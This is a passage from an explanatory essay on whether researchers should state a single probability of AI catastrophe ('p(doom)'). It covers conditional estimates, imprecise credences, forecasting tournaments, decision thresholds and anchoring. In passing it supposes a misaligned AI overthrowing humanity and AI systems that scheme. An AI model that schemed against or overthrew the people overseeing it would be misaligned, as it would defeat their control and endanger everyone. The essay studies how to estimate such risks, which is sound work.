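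Someone can coherently describe a change in the odds of survival without giving a starting point, since doubling the odds always adds 1 to their base-2 logarithm. But the value of the change depends on the starting point. If the odds are 1 to 1, doubling them raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 67 percent. If they are 1 to 1,000, doubling them raises it from about 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent. A government deciding whether to fund that change or a programme against pandemics would need to know how much the chance of survival would rise.

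Yudkowsky has a better defence, because the book's title is a conditional statement. Someone who is 99 percent sure that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and who sees a 50 percent chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it, has a p(doom) of 49.5 percent. Yudkowsky can be nearly certain of the conditional statement and have no settled view about what governments will do. Refusing to give one overall number is then consistent with his beliefs and follows from his objection that doom depends on what people do.

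That defence doesn't cover the conditional statement itself. A review of the book on the legal site Lawfare argued that the central thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI system, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Suppose all three have to go badly for everyone to die. If each has a 90 percent chance of going badly, given that the previous ones did, the chance of all three going badly is 0.9³, or 73 percent. To get above 95 percent, the three chances would have to average more than 98 percent.

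Yudkowsky says calculations like this commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. He may be right that the critic's 90% estimates are too low, but to settle that, both sides would have to give the probabilities they would use instead.

Yudkowsky's objections about rough intuitions and lack of training also apply to near-certainty. If people can't translate their intuitions into "80 percent" without distorting them, they are no more justified in concluding that "everyone dies". He can refuse to give a number without contradicting himself, but his verdict is harder to check without the numbers behind it.

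### Can we forecast something we control?

The physicist Michael Nielsen asked himself for his probability of doom in an imaginary interview in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He answered that the concept was "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on people's choices, some of which would make doom almost inevitable within decades and others extremely unlikely. The term had begun to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change anything. He thought its main use was marketing. He still wrote that the risk was large enough for people to take it very seriously.

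Researchers who refuse to give a number could argue that a probability means nothing when people can affect the outcome, or that it misleads those people.

The first argument is wrong, because people can usefully estimate the chance of something that depends on human choices. The solicitor who gave the house sale an 80 percent chance knows that the buyer might still pull out. She may put the chance that the buyer goes ahead at 90 percent, and the chance that the sale then completes in time at 90 percent, which makes 81 percent overall. The seller can use that figure to decide whether to book a removal van. A LessWrong reader who disagreed with Nielsen pointed out that people reasonably ask whether their side will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, although both depend enormously on what people do.

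Another reader gave a 7 percent chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years, or 98 percent if somebody could magically stop all AI research, and asked whether this was misleading too. A commenter who had welcomed Nielsen's refusal replied that the estimates weren't misleading at all, because they included a time frame and showed what the reader thought would help. Jan Leike had also told Rob Wiblin that people could still greatly influence how AI turned out, but he agreed to a range.

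The second argument is much stronger. The buyer in the house sale can't use the solicitor's 81 percent to decide whether to go ahead. She needs the two figures behind it, which are 90 percent if she does and zero if she doesn't. It would be a mistake for her to treat the 81 percent as a fact about the sale, because part of it is a guess about whether she will go ahead. An employee of an AI company who says that doom is 20 percent likely and goes back to work may be making the same mistake, since part of his 20 percent is the chance that companies like his will be careless.

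A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* used asteroids to explain the problem. A government deciding whether to fund asteroid deflection needs to know the chance of an impact if nobody does anything. The actual chance is lower, but only because people would probably try to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, some people give a low p(doom) because they already expect governments to step in.

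Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it describes. Suppose that two companies are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if both slow down and 40 percent otherwise, and each will slow down only if it expects the other to. Then 5 percent is the right forecast if both expect restraint, and 40 percent is right if both expect a race. Nothing about the technology determines which forecast to publish. If the head of one company announces that the risk is 40 percent, her rival can infer that she expects a race and won't slow down, so the rival won't either.

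In that case she has a good reason not to give a single number, but she can still give both figures and say what each depends on. If her rival believes her, giving both figures is also a better argument for slowing down than saying nothing or saying "40 percent".

Most people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe don't run an AI company, so their own choices probably have little effect on it. One LessWrong commenter guessed that the difference between his best and worst possible choices would change the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. If so, he can say "30 percent" without worrying about whether that takes his own behaviour into account. Another commenter used to tell people that giving a probability that depends on one's own actions made no sense. They asked whether he really thought he could change it by more than a couple of percent, and he admitted that this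 was a pretty good reply.

A probability of catastrophe is less useful when the person giving it has power over the outcome. According to someone who has discussed it with him, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that changing the chief executive of an AI company could move his p(doom) by at least ten percentage points.

Small effects can add up. If 2,000 researchers could each lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and their effects were additive, together they could lower it by 20 percentage points. Similarly, a single vote almost never decides an election, but a party will lose if all its supporters stay home for that reason. When researchers decide something together, or a government decides on behalf of millions, they should compare the probability of catastrophe under each option.

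Some people go further and say that even someone acting alone should count the effect of everyone who reasons similarly, because they will probably make the same decision. Critics reply that two people rarely reason alike enough for one to treat the other's choice as her own. The case for conditional probabilities doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because groups often make decisions together.

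### The case for answering

Some readers of Yudkowsky's thread thought that refusing was the bigger mistake. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* called "What's your P(AI takeover)" a totally reasonable question, and said it would be "crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" when talking about the risk of takeover. He didn't understand the objection, especially since he considered Yudkowsky overconfident on this subject. He found conditional probabilities more useful in his own work, but argued that anyone trying to prevent a takeover should have some picture of how it might happen, and should be able to use it to reach at least a rough number.

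Refusals can also hide how worried someone is. A LessWrong reader who disliked the term "p(doom)" conceded that many people who work on AI safety are cheerful and never mention how much danger they think we are in, so others assume they are fairly optimistic. If someone asks them how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for their p(doom) usually gets the real answer, even from people who begin by saying they hate the question.

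*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking for a number mainly when talking to strangers, so that you can follow up with "why?". For example, the writer might ask someone who builds more capable systems at a leading AI company. If the employee says less than 1 percent, the writer will explain the basic arguments, which the employee has probably not heard. If the employee says 80 percent, they can skip the arguments and discuss what people in that job should do. The writer thinks the number isn't very useful between two people who already know the arguments, and concedes that people adjust their numbers to match other people's.

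Nielsen points out that the most convincing argument that AI is dangerous would be a detailed, concrete path to extinction, and that publishing one would add to the danger. Someone who knows of such a path might responsibly give a number but keep the best reason for it private. A reader of his essay replied that a good argument needs much less detail than a blueprint.

The defence also shows what a number can leave out. The writer's own p(doom) is about 80 percent. Most of the remaining 20 points come from the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If this possibility accounts for 15 of the 20 points, and the policy would certainly work, then the chance of doom without the policy is 0.80/0.85, or 94 percent. Someone who heard only "80 percent" wouldn't know that the writer considers doom close to certain unless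 the government steps in, though the writer needed only one more sentence to explain this.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and regularly asks his guests for their p(doom), thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of useful information, namely whether the guest is between 10 and 90 percent or is confident one way or the other. He says he would find it pointless to argue about 30 versus 70 percent if nearly everyone were in the 10 to 90 percent range. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the idea of giving such a probability or name a figure like 0.1 percent, which he considers crazy.

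A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one guest in three falls outside the range, learning whether a guest does is worth

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

so Shapira's estimate is about right for his show. In a group where only one person in twenty fell outside the range, the same question would be worth 0.29 bits. That fits the view in *In partial defence of p(doom)* that the number is worth asking for among strangers and rarely among colleagues.

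Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, the physicist who wrote *Life 3.0*, and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and Ball put his below 0.1 percent. Shapira found the debate much clearer after that, because the gap seemed to explain why they wanted different policies. It may well have, since few precautions would look worthwhile to both of them. But a person's policy views could also explain their number. Nielsen thinks that many people choose their position on AI risk by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest", and someone who already opposes regulation may settle on a low number to match. The number would still indicate that person's position, but persuading them to raise it wouldn't change which policies they supported.

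In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters and specialists tried to change one another's estimates. One participant found it frustrating to argue over a well-defined version of p(doom), but doing so showed him that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century at all, rather than whether such an AI would be safe.

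## Does deep uncertainty justify withholding a single probability?

Most of the objections to p(doom) so far have been about how people use the number. A more basic objection is that the evidence doesn't support any particular number, because AI catastrophe is a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody can defend a single model or probability distribution as the right one. Someone who accepts this may have no better reason to say 20 percent than 5 or 60, and may conclude that she shouldn't give a single probability.

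In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker knows that some of his bottles will burst, but since the share hardly changes from year to year, he can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer considering a larger factory has no such record, because no earlier decision was similar enough. Knight still expected the manufacturer to form an estimate and to judge how far to trust it.

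Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently when they bet. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A player draws one ball and wins £100 if its colour matches the bet.

| Bet | Balls that win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
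| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red over black, but many of the same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single probability for each colour fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think that p(red) > p(black), but someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" should think that p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), which simplifies to p(black) > p(red).

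Both times, these players picked the bet whose chance they knew. Ellsberg wrote that some people kept both preferences even after thinking the conflict through, and he didn't consider them unreasonable.

### A set of probabilities instead of one

The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory for such people in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and the philosopher James Joyce defended the idea in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010). Joyce compares the set of probabilities in an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have an exact probability for everything. The person believes whatever the whole committee agrees on. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3.

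If someone holds a set of probabilities for an event, the lowest is the most she will pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and the highest is the least she will sell it for, as in the spread Emmett Shear described.

A committee can represent a lack of preference that persists when one option gets slightly better, which a single number can't. Suppose Anna gives a 50 percent chance that present methods can control superintelligence, and is indifferent between winning £100 if they can and winning £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If the prize for the AI bet rises to £101, she should prefer that bet. Someone whose committee runs from 10 to 90 percent still won't have a preference, because an extra pound is too little to make the members agree. Many people who say they have no idea about AI would probably react like this second person.

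When new evidence arrives, each committee member updates separately. If the evidence is three times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, every member multiplies the odds of catastrophe by three. The member at 10 percent moves to 25, and the one at 90 moves to about 96. The range shifts upwards, but the members' odds still differ by the same factor. If the committee runs from 0 to 100 percent, its extreme members never move, because three times zero is still zero. Someone who wants to learn from evidence therefore can't begin with complete ignorance, and even a range of 10 to 90 percent includes some opinion.

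### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would assign a single probability to every claim. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, which makes this a good case for using a set of probabilities instead.

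Elga offers two bets, one right after the other, to someone who knows that both are coming. The bet against toothpaste wins £15 if the next object isn't toothpaste and loses £10 if it is. The bet on toothpaste wins £15 if the object is toothpaste and loses £10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain £5.

If p is the probability of toothpaste, the expected gains are

against: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p,

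on: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

The bet against toothpaste is worth taking when p is below 60 percent, and the bet on it is worth taking when p is above 40 percent. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a single probability always takes at least one bet. Suppose instead that someone's committee has estimates running from 10 to 90 percent, and that she bets only when every member approves. By the members' estimates, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of £7.50 to a gain of £12.50. She therefore turns down both bets, although taking both would guarantee her £5.

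The natural reply is that she should consider the bets together. Every member of her committee agrees that the pair is worth £5, so she can plan to take both. Elga asks what happens if she has already refused the bet against toothpaste. She lost no money by refusing it and learned nothing about the bag, so her choice now is the same as if the stranger had offered only the bet on toothpaste. She was allowed to refuse that bet on its own, so it is unclear why she should have to accept it now.

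Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014), in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?*, answer that Elga asks too much, and that someone with a set of probabilities can still make a sensible series of decisions. This seems right, but such a person has to make plans and stick to them, which someone with a single number doesn't need to do. Without such a plan, a government that considers safeguards one at a time might reject one that helps only if AI systems scheme, and then reject another that helps only if they don't, although the two together would be certain to help.

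### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White raises an objection about learning in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). Suppose a woman has no idea whether some claim is true, and her committee's probabilities for it range from 10 to 90 percent. A friend who knows the answer writes "true" on one side of a fair coin and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side. He paints over the coin's original markings, so she can read the words but can't tell which side is heads. Before he tosses it, her whole committee gives heads a probability of 50 percent.

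The coin lands with "true" facing up. That side is heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so heads is now exactly as likely as the claim. Her credence in heads therefore widens from 50 percent to a range of 10 to 90 percent. If "false" had come up, heads would have been exactly as likely as the claim being false, and her credence would have widened to the same range. Philosophers call this widening dilation, and she knew before the toss that it would happen whichever side came up.

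Before the toss, she would have paid 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads. Once she has seen either word, she won't pay more than 10p, so she seems better off not looking.

Joyce replies that the word she saw was relevant after all, because it tied the result of the toss to a claim on which her committee was already divided. A bet on heads became a bet on that claim. Someone with a single probability can shift in a similar way. If he gives the claim a 30 percent chance, he will give heads 30 percent after seeing "true" and 70 percent after seeing "false". His probability for heads would stay the same only if he gave the claim exactly 50 percent.

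The reply explains why her range widens, but not why she should let that cost her money. With 100 such coins and 100 unrelated claims, every member of her committee expects about 50 heads before the tosses, so 100 tickets at 40p each are a bargain. As with Elga's bets, she can avoid the loss by planning, which here means buying the tickets before she looks. Neither objection shows that her evidence about the claim supported a single probability.

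### Do AI forecasts have anything behind them?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied a related argument to AI in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, but they object to governments acting on one that nobody can justify to the people the policy would burden, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They argue that a forecaster could justify a number with past cases, a theory or a personal track record, and that forecasts of AI extinction have none of these.

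Insurers estimate risk from past cases. If two analysts use different sets of accident data, their estimates of a driver's risk might differ by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems and not the ones people are worried about.

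A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can work out how often large impacts should happen from data on thousands of small ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has equations that can predict technical progress or the behaviour of governments in this way.

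That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how long a record would have to be to show that a forecaster overestimates small probabilities. They compare two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent to an event with a one in a million chance. It would take about a hundred million questions to be fairly sure that F would score better than G under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

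This is because G's habit affects only a small fraction ε of the questions, here 1 percent, and changes the scores on those only slightly. Averaged over all questions, the gap between the two scores is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score. Random variation in the average scores shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed to detect the gap grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

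These numbers are so large because 99 percent of the questions don't help distinguish F from G. A test of only rare events would be much shorter. If G gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen, but G's forecasts would put the chance of that at 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So such a test can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt still holds, though, because someone who does well on 300 rare events of other kinds might not do well on AI.

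Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe AI could change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. They leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low because, they say, advocates use only high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom.

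One of their readers replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. The essay ends by claiming that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can forecast that risk, it is hard to see how the two writers know what would raise it.

Liron Shapira was harsher, accusing Kapoor in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. That doesn't quite answer an argument about what governments owe their citizens. Molly Hickman, who worked on forecasting tournaments before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, replied more constructively in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that stated probabilities let people see who keeps getting AI progress right, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other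 non-numerical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of this. They think forecasts of milestones, such as how AI will affect particular jobs, can be useful in policy because people will be able to check them.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has spent years defending probabilities for events that happen only once. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he argues that a probability isn't meant to show how much the person giving it knows. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a coin you suspect is biased if you don't know which way. Alexander thinks using the same number for both is as harmless as answering "no" to two questions when one answer rests on dozens of studies and the other on common sense, since people who want to know how much evidence there is can ask.

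He also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. He argues that an oil trader who relies on their forecasts, such as a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. If a philosopher refuses to call that 17 percent a probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability". He puts his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20 percent, and says we should treat it exactly like a probability.

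Samotsvety's success shows that skilled people can forecast one-off political events but, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, not that they can forecast AI catastrophe. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than probabilities about impeachment, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle. The three still disagree about whether a lightly held probability should influence a government.

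Alexander's treatment of complete ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, and that people who find this absurd know quite a lot, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts of the podcast Increments attacked all five of his arguments and called his use of 50 percent, among other things, insane.

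When someone knows nothing about a question, a set of probabilities seems more honest than a single one, because the single number depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose total uncertainty means giving 50 percent to the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" The same reasoning gives 50 percent to bloxors having a second nonsense property, and to their having a third. If it turns out that no bloxor can have more than one of these properties, the three probabilities can't add up to 150 percent, so at least one has to fall, although nobody has learned anything about which property bloxors have.

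Alexander has a strong case, though, that uncertainty about AI is no reason to think it safe. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that we should "take the plunge" because nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, and we would not find that reassuring.

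Alexander considers whether Cowen could rely on past cases. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species has disappeared each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Cowen would need a reason to rely on the inventions rather than the species. He also couldn't say that extinction has a 1 percent chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, since anyone can invent more outcomes and nothing makes them equally likely. In the same post, Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent. His later estimate of 20 percent covers only the period up to 2100, so the lower figure doesn't show that he became less worried.

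Uncertainty about an argument can itself raise a very low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied calculations that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, wouldn't destroy the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster X only on the assumption that its argument A is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

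Suppose somebody argues that the risk of AI catastrophe is one in a million, and there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong. If the risk would be 10 percent in that case, the overall probability is slightly over 0.1 percent, about a thousand times the original estimate. The same calculation lowers estimates close to 100 percent. If an argument puts the risk at 99 percent but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would again be 10 percent in that case, the overall probability is about 90 percent.

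Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for such mistakes. But no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the most important number in the formula may be a guess. This makes any exact answer hard to defend, and "practically zero" just as hard.

### What happened when people tried

The best evidence about the quality of these estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 specialists in AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They gave probabilities, debated them in teams, and then gave new ones. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the AI specialists' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI specialists said 12 percent or more, and a quarter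 said 0.25 percent or less.

Participants could earn money for persuading others, but after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, in a contest that would not be settled for decades. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where being wrong could soon have embarrassed them.

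The institute also found that the form of a question can change the answer enormously. The 912 college graduates it surveyed gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

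| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell which had the larger effect. The format may have mattered on its own. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5 percent" as less risky than "1 in 20". A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore be content to answer 1 percent, but find 1 in 100 much too high and give a lower probability. To help show whether the format or the examples matter more, a reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, suggested a test in which one group would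 see mostly tiny chances as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for dying from lightning, and the other would see more everyday chances as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

The result is a serious reason for caution about surveys of the public. It is weaker evidence about specialists, whom the institute didn't test in this way. One of its employees expected the effect to be smaller among specialists, because most had already formed an opinion, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would matter, since a change of format that lowered the AI specialists' median by a factor of only eight would bring it down to about the superforecasters' figure.

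Long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons that experts made in 1988 and 1997 and that came due by 2022. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. The researchers chose these subjects because both change slowly and have a long history, whereas AI changes quickly and has a short one.

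Some of the tournament's short-term questions can now be scored. In 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, while specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions, and accuracy had little connection with how worried a person was about extinction. These results make it harder to settle the dispute by trusting the better forecasters. They also count against treating the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the safe default, since people who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate what it could do.

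### When a range is enough to act on

Governments can't wait until philosophers agree about imprecise credences. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost a country 100 units, and that a precaution would reduce the loss to 50. The precaution saves 50 units with probability p, so its expected benefit is 50p. If it costs c units, it is worth taking when

50p > c, or p > c/50.

If the precaution costs 4 units, this decision threshold is 8 percent. Everyone whose estimate is between 10 and 90 percent should then support the precaution, and choosing one number from the range wouldn't change the decision. If the precaution costs 20 units, the threshold is 40 percent. The precaution would then lose 15 units on average if p is 10 percent and gain 25 if p is 90 percent, so the government needs a further rule besides the range to decide.

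It could use expected value, which requires a single credence. Among the colleagues who all gave a range of 10 to 90 percent, one averaged his beliefs to 34 percent and another to 50 percent, and those two would disagree about this precaution.

The country could use maximin, choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. One version compares the worst expected losses in the range, which occur at p = 90 percent. There the country expects to lose 90 units without the precaution and 45 plus the precaution's cost with it, so the precaution is worth taking at any cost below 45. A cruder version compares the worst outcomes without using probabilities. These are losses of 100 units without the precaution and 50 plus its cost with it, so the precaution is worth taking at any cost below 50, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion.

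Or the government could act only when every probability in the range favours acting.

| Rule | Cost 4 | Cost 20 | Cost 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, credence 34% | Take | Leave | Leave |
| Expected value, credence 50% | Take | Take | Leave |
| Maximin, worst expected loss | Take | Take | Leave |
| Maximin, worst outcome | Take | Take | Take |
| Act only if all agree | Take | No agreement | Leave |

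The worst-outcome version depends heavily on how a precaution works. If the precaution halves the chance of the catastrophe instead of the damage, its expected benefit is still 50p. But the worst outcome with the precaution is to pay for it and lose the 100 units anyway, so the rule rejects it even at a cost of 4. Most precautions against extinction work this way, because extinction can't be partial.

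The effect of acting only on full agreement depends on what counts as acting. At a cost of 20, a government that needs agreement before it imposes the precaution won't impose it. A government with the same beliefs that needs agreement before it lets companies go ahead without the precaution will impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. Someone who thinks companies have no right to risk other people's lives would put it on the companies. The width of the range doesn't help decide who should bear that burden.

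Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to choose policies that suit many possible levels of risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. A precaution that costs 4 units and brings 5 units of ordinary benefits passes both tests at any probability. One that costs 20 and brings 5 fails the first test, although it would be well worth taking if p were 60 percent.

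### Jones's thresholds

The economist Charles Jones has tried to replace these invented units with estimates of what people will pay to stay alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the coronavirus pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American regulators often value a life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. The right amount to spend depends on how well the spending works, but Jones concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

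His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), examines when a society should stop using AI. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. A year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Society should keep using AI as long as that ratio is below 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to further consumption.

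How fast that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to rise from 6 to 10, and the chance of extinction over that time is about a third. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, which economists describe as a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

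The model also implies a threshold for starting at all. With a ratio of 6 and growth of 10 percent, the yearly risk has to be below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent, which is roughly 15 percent over a decade. A range of 10 to 90 percent for the next decade includes values on both sides of that threshold. If AI made consumption grow by only 5 percent a year, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent over the decade, and anyone with that range would have to decide against starting.

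## Do stated numbers anchor listeners and cost speakers?

A researcher who has a probability in mind may have social reasons not to share it. If she says 20 percent, her listeners may move their own estimates towards 20 without having thought much about AI. She may also lose their attention, or her standing among colleagues, if they think 20 is wrong. Psychologists have studied the first effect, anchoring, for half a century. Evidence on the second is more limited, and some of the best comes from what happened to two Anthropic researchers in the autumn of 2026.

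### A wheel and a pair of dice

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already heard. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped at, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen a 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't weaken the effect.

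The two wheel numbers were 55 points apart and the two medians were 20 points apart, so the gap between the answers was about 36 percent of the gap between the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they are given and don't move far enough away from it. Other psychologists think that asking whether the answer could be 65 brings to mind reasons why it might be. If so, an interviewer who asks "Could it be as high as 90 percent?" prompts the guest to think of ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

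In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) replicated the anchoring effect with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, for instance, some participants saw 1,500 miles and others saw 6,000. Across four questions of this kind, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by roughly 1.2 to 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary within a group). Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. But participants could have taken 6,000 miles as a hint from the experimenter, which they could not do with a number chosen by spinning a wheel.

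Anchors can influence experts too, even when the number is plainly meaningless. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave 52 German lawyers a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to always total either 3 or 9. Each lawyer threw the dice, said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the total, and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9, a difference equal to about 42 percent of the gap between the anchors. The study was small, but the lawyers were choosing a sentence in their own field.

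Most people know as little about the chance of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), as Tversky and Kahneman's participants knew about the United Nations. In the wheel experiment, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 36 percent of the gap between their anchors. If the same held for p(doom), an audience that had first considered 60 percent would give estimates about 18 points higher than one that had first considered 10 percent.

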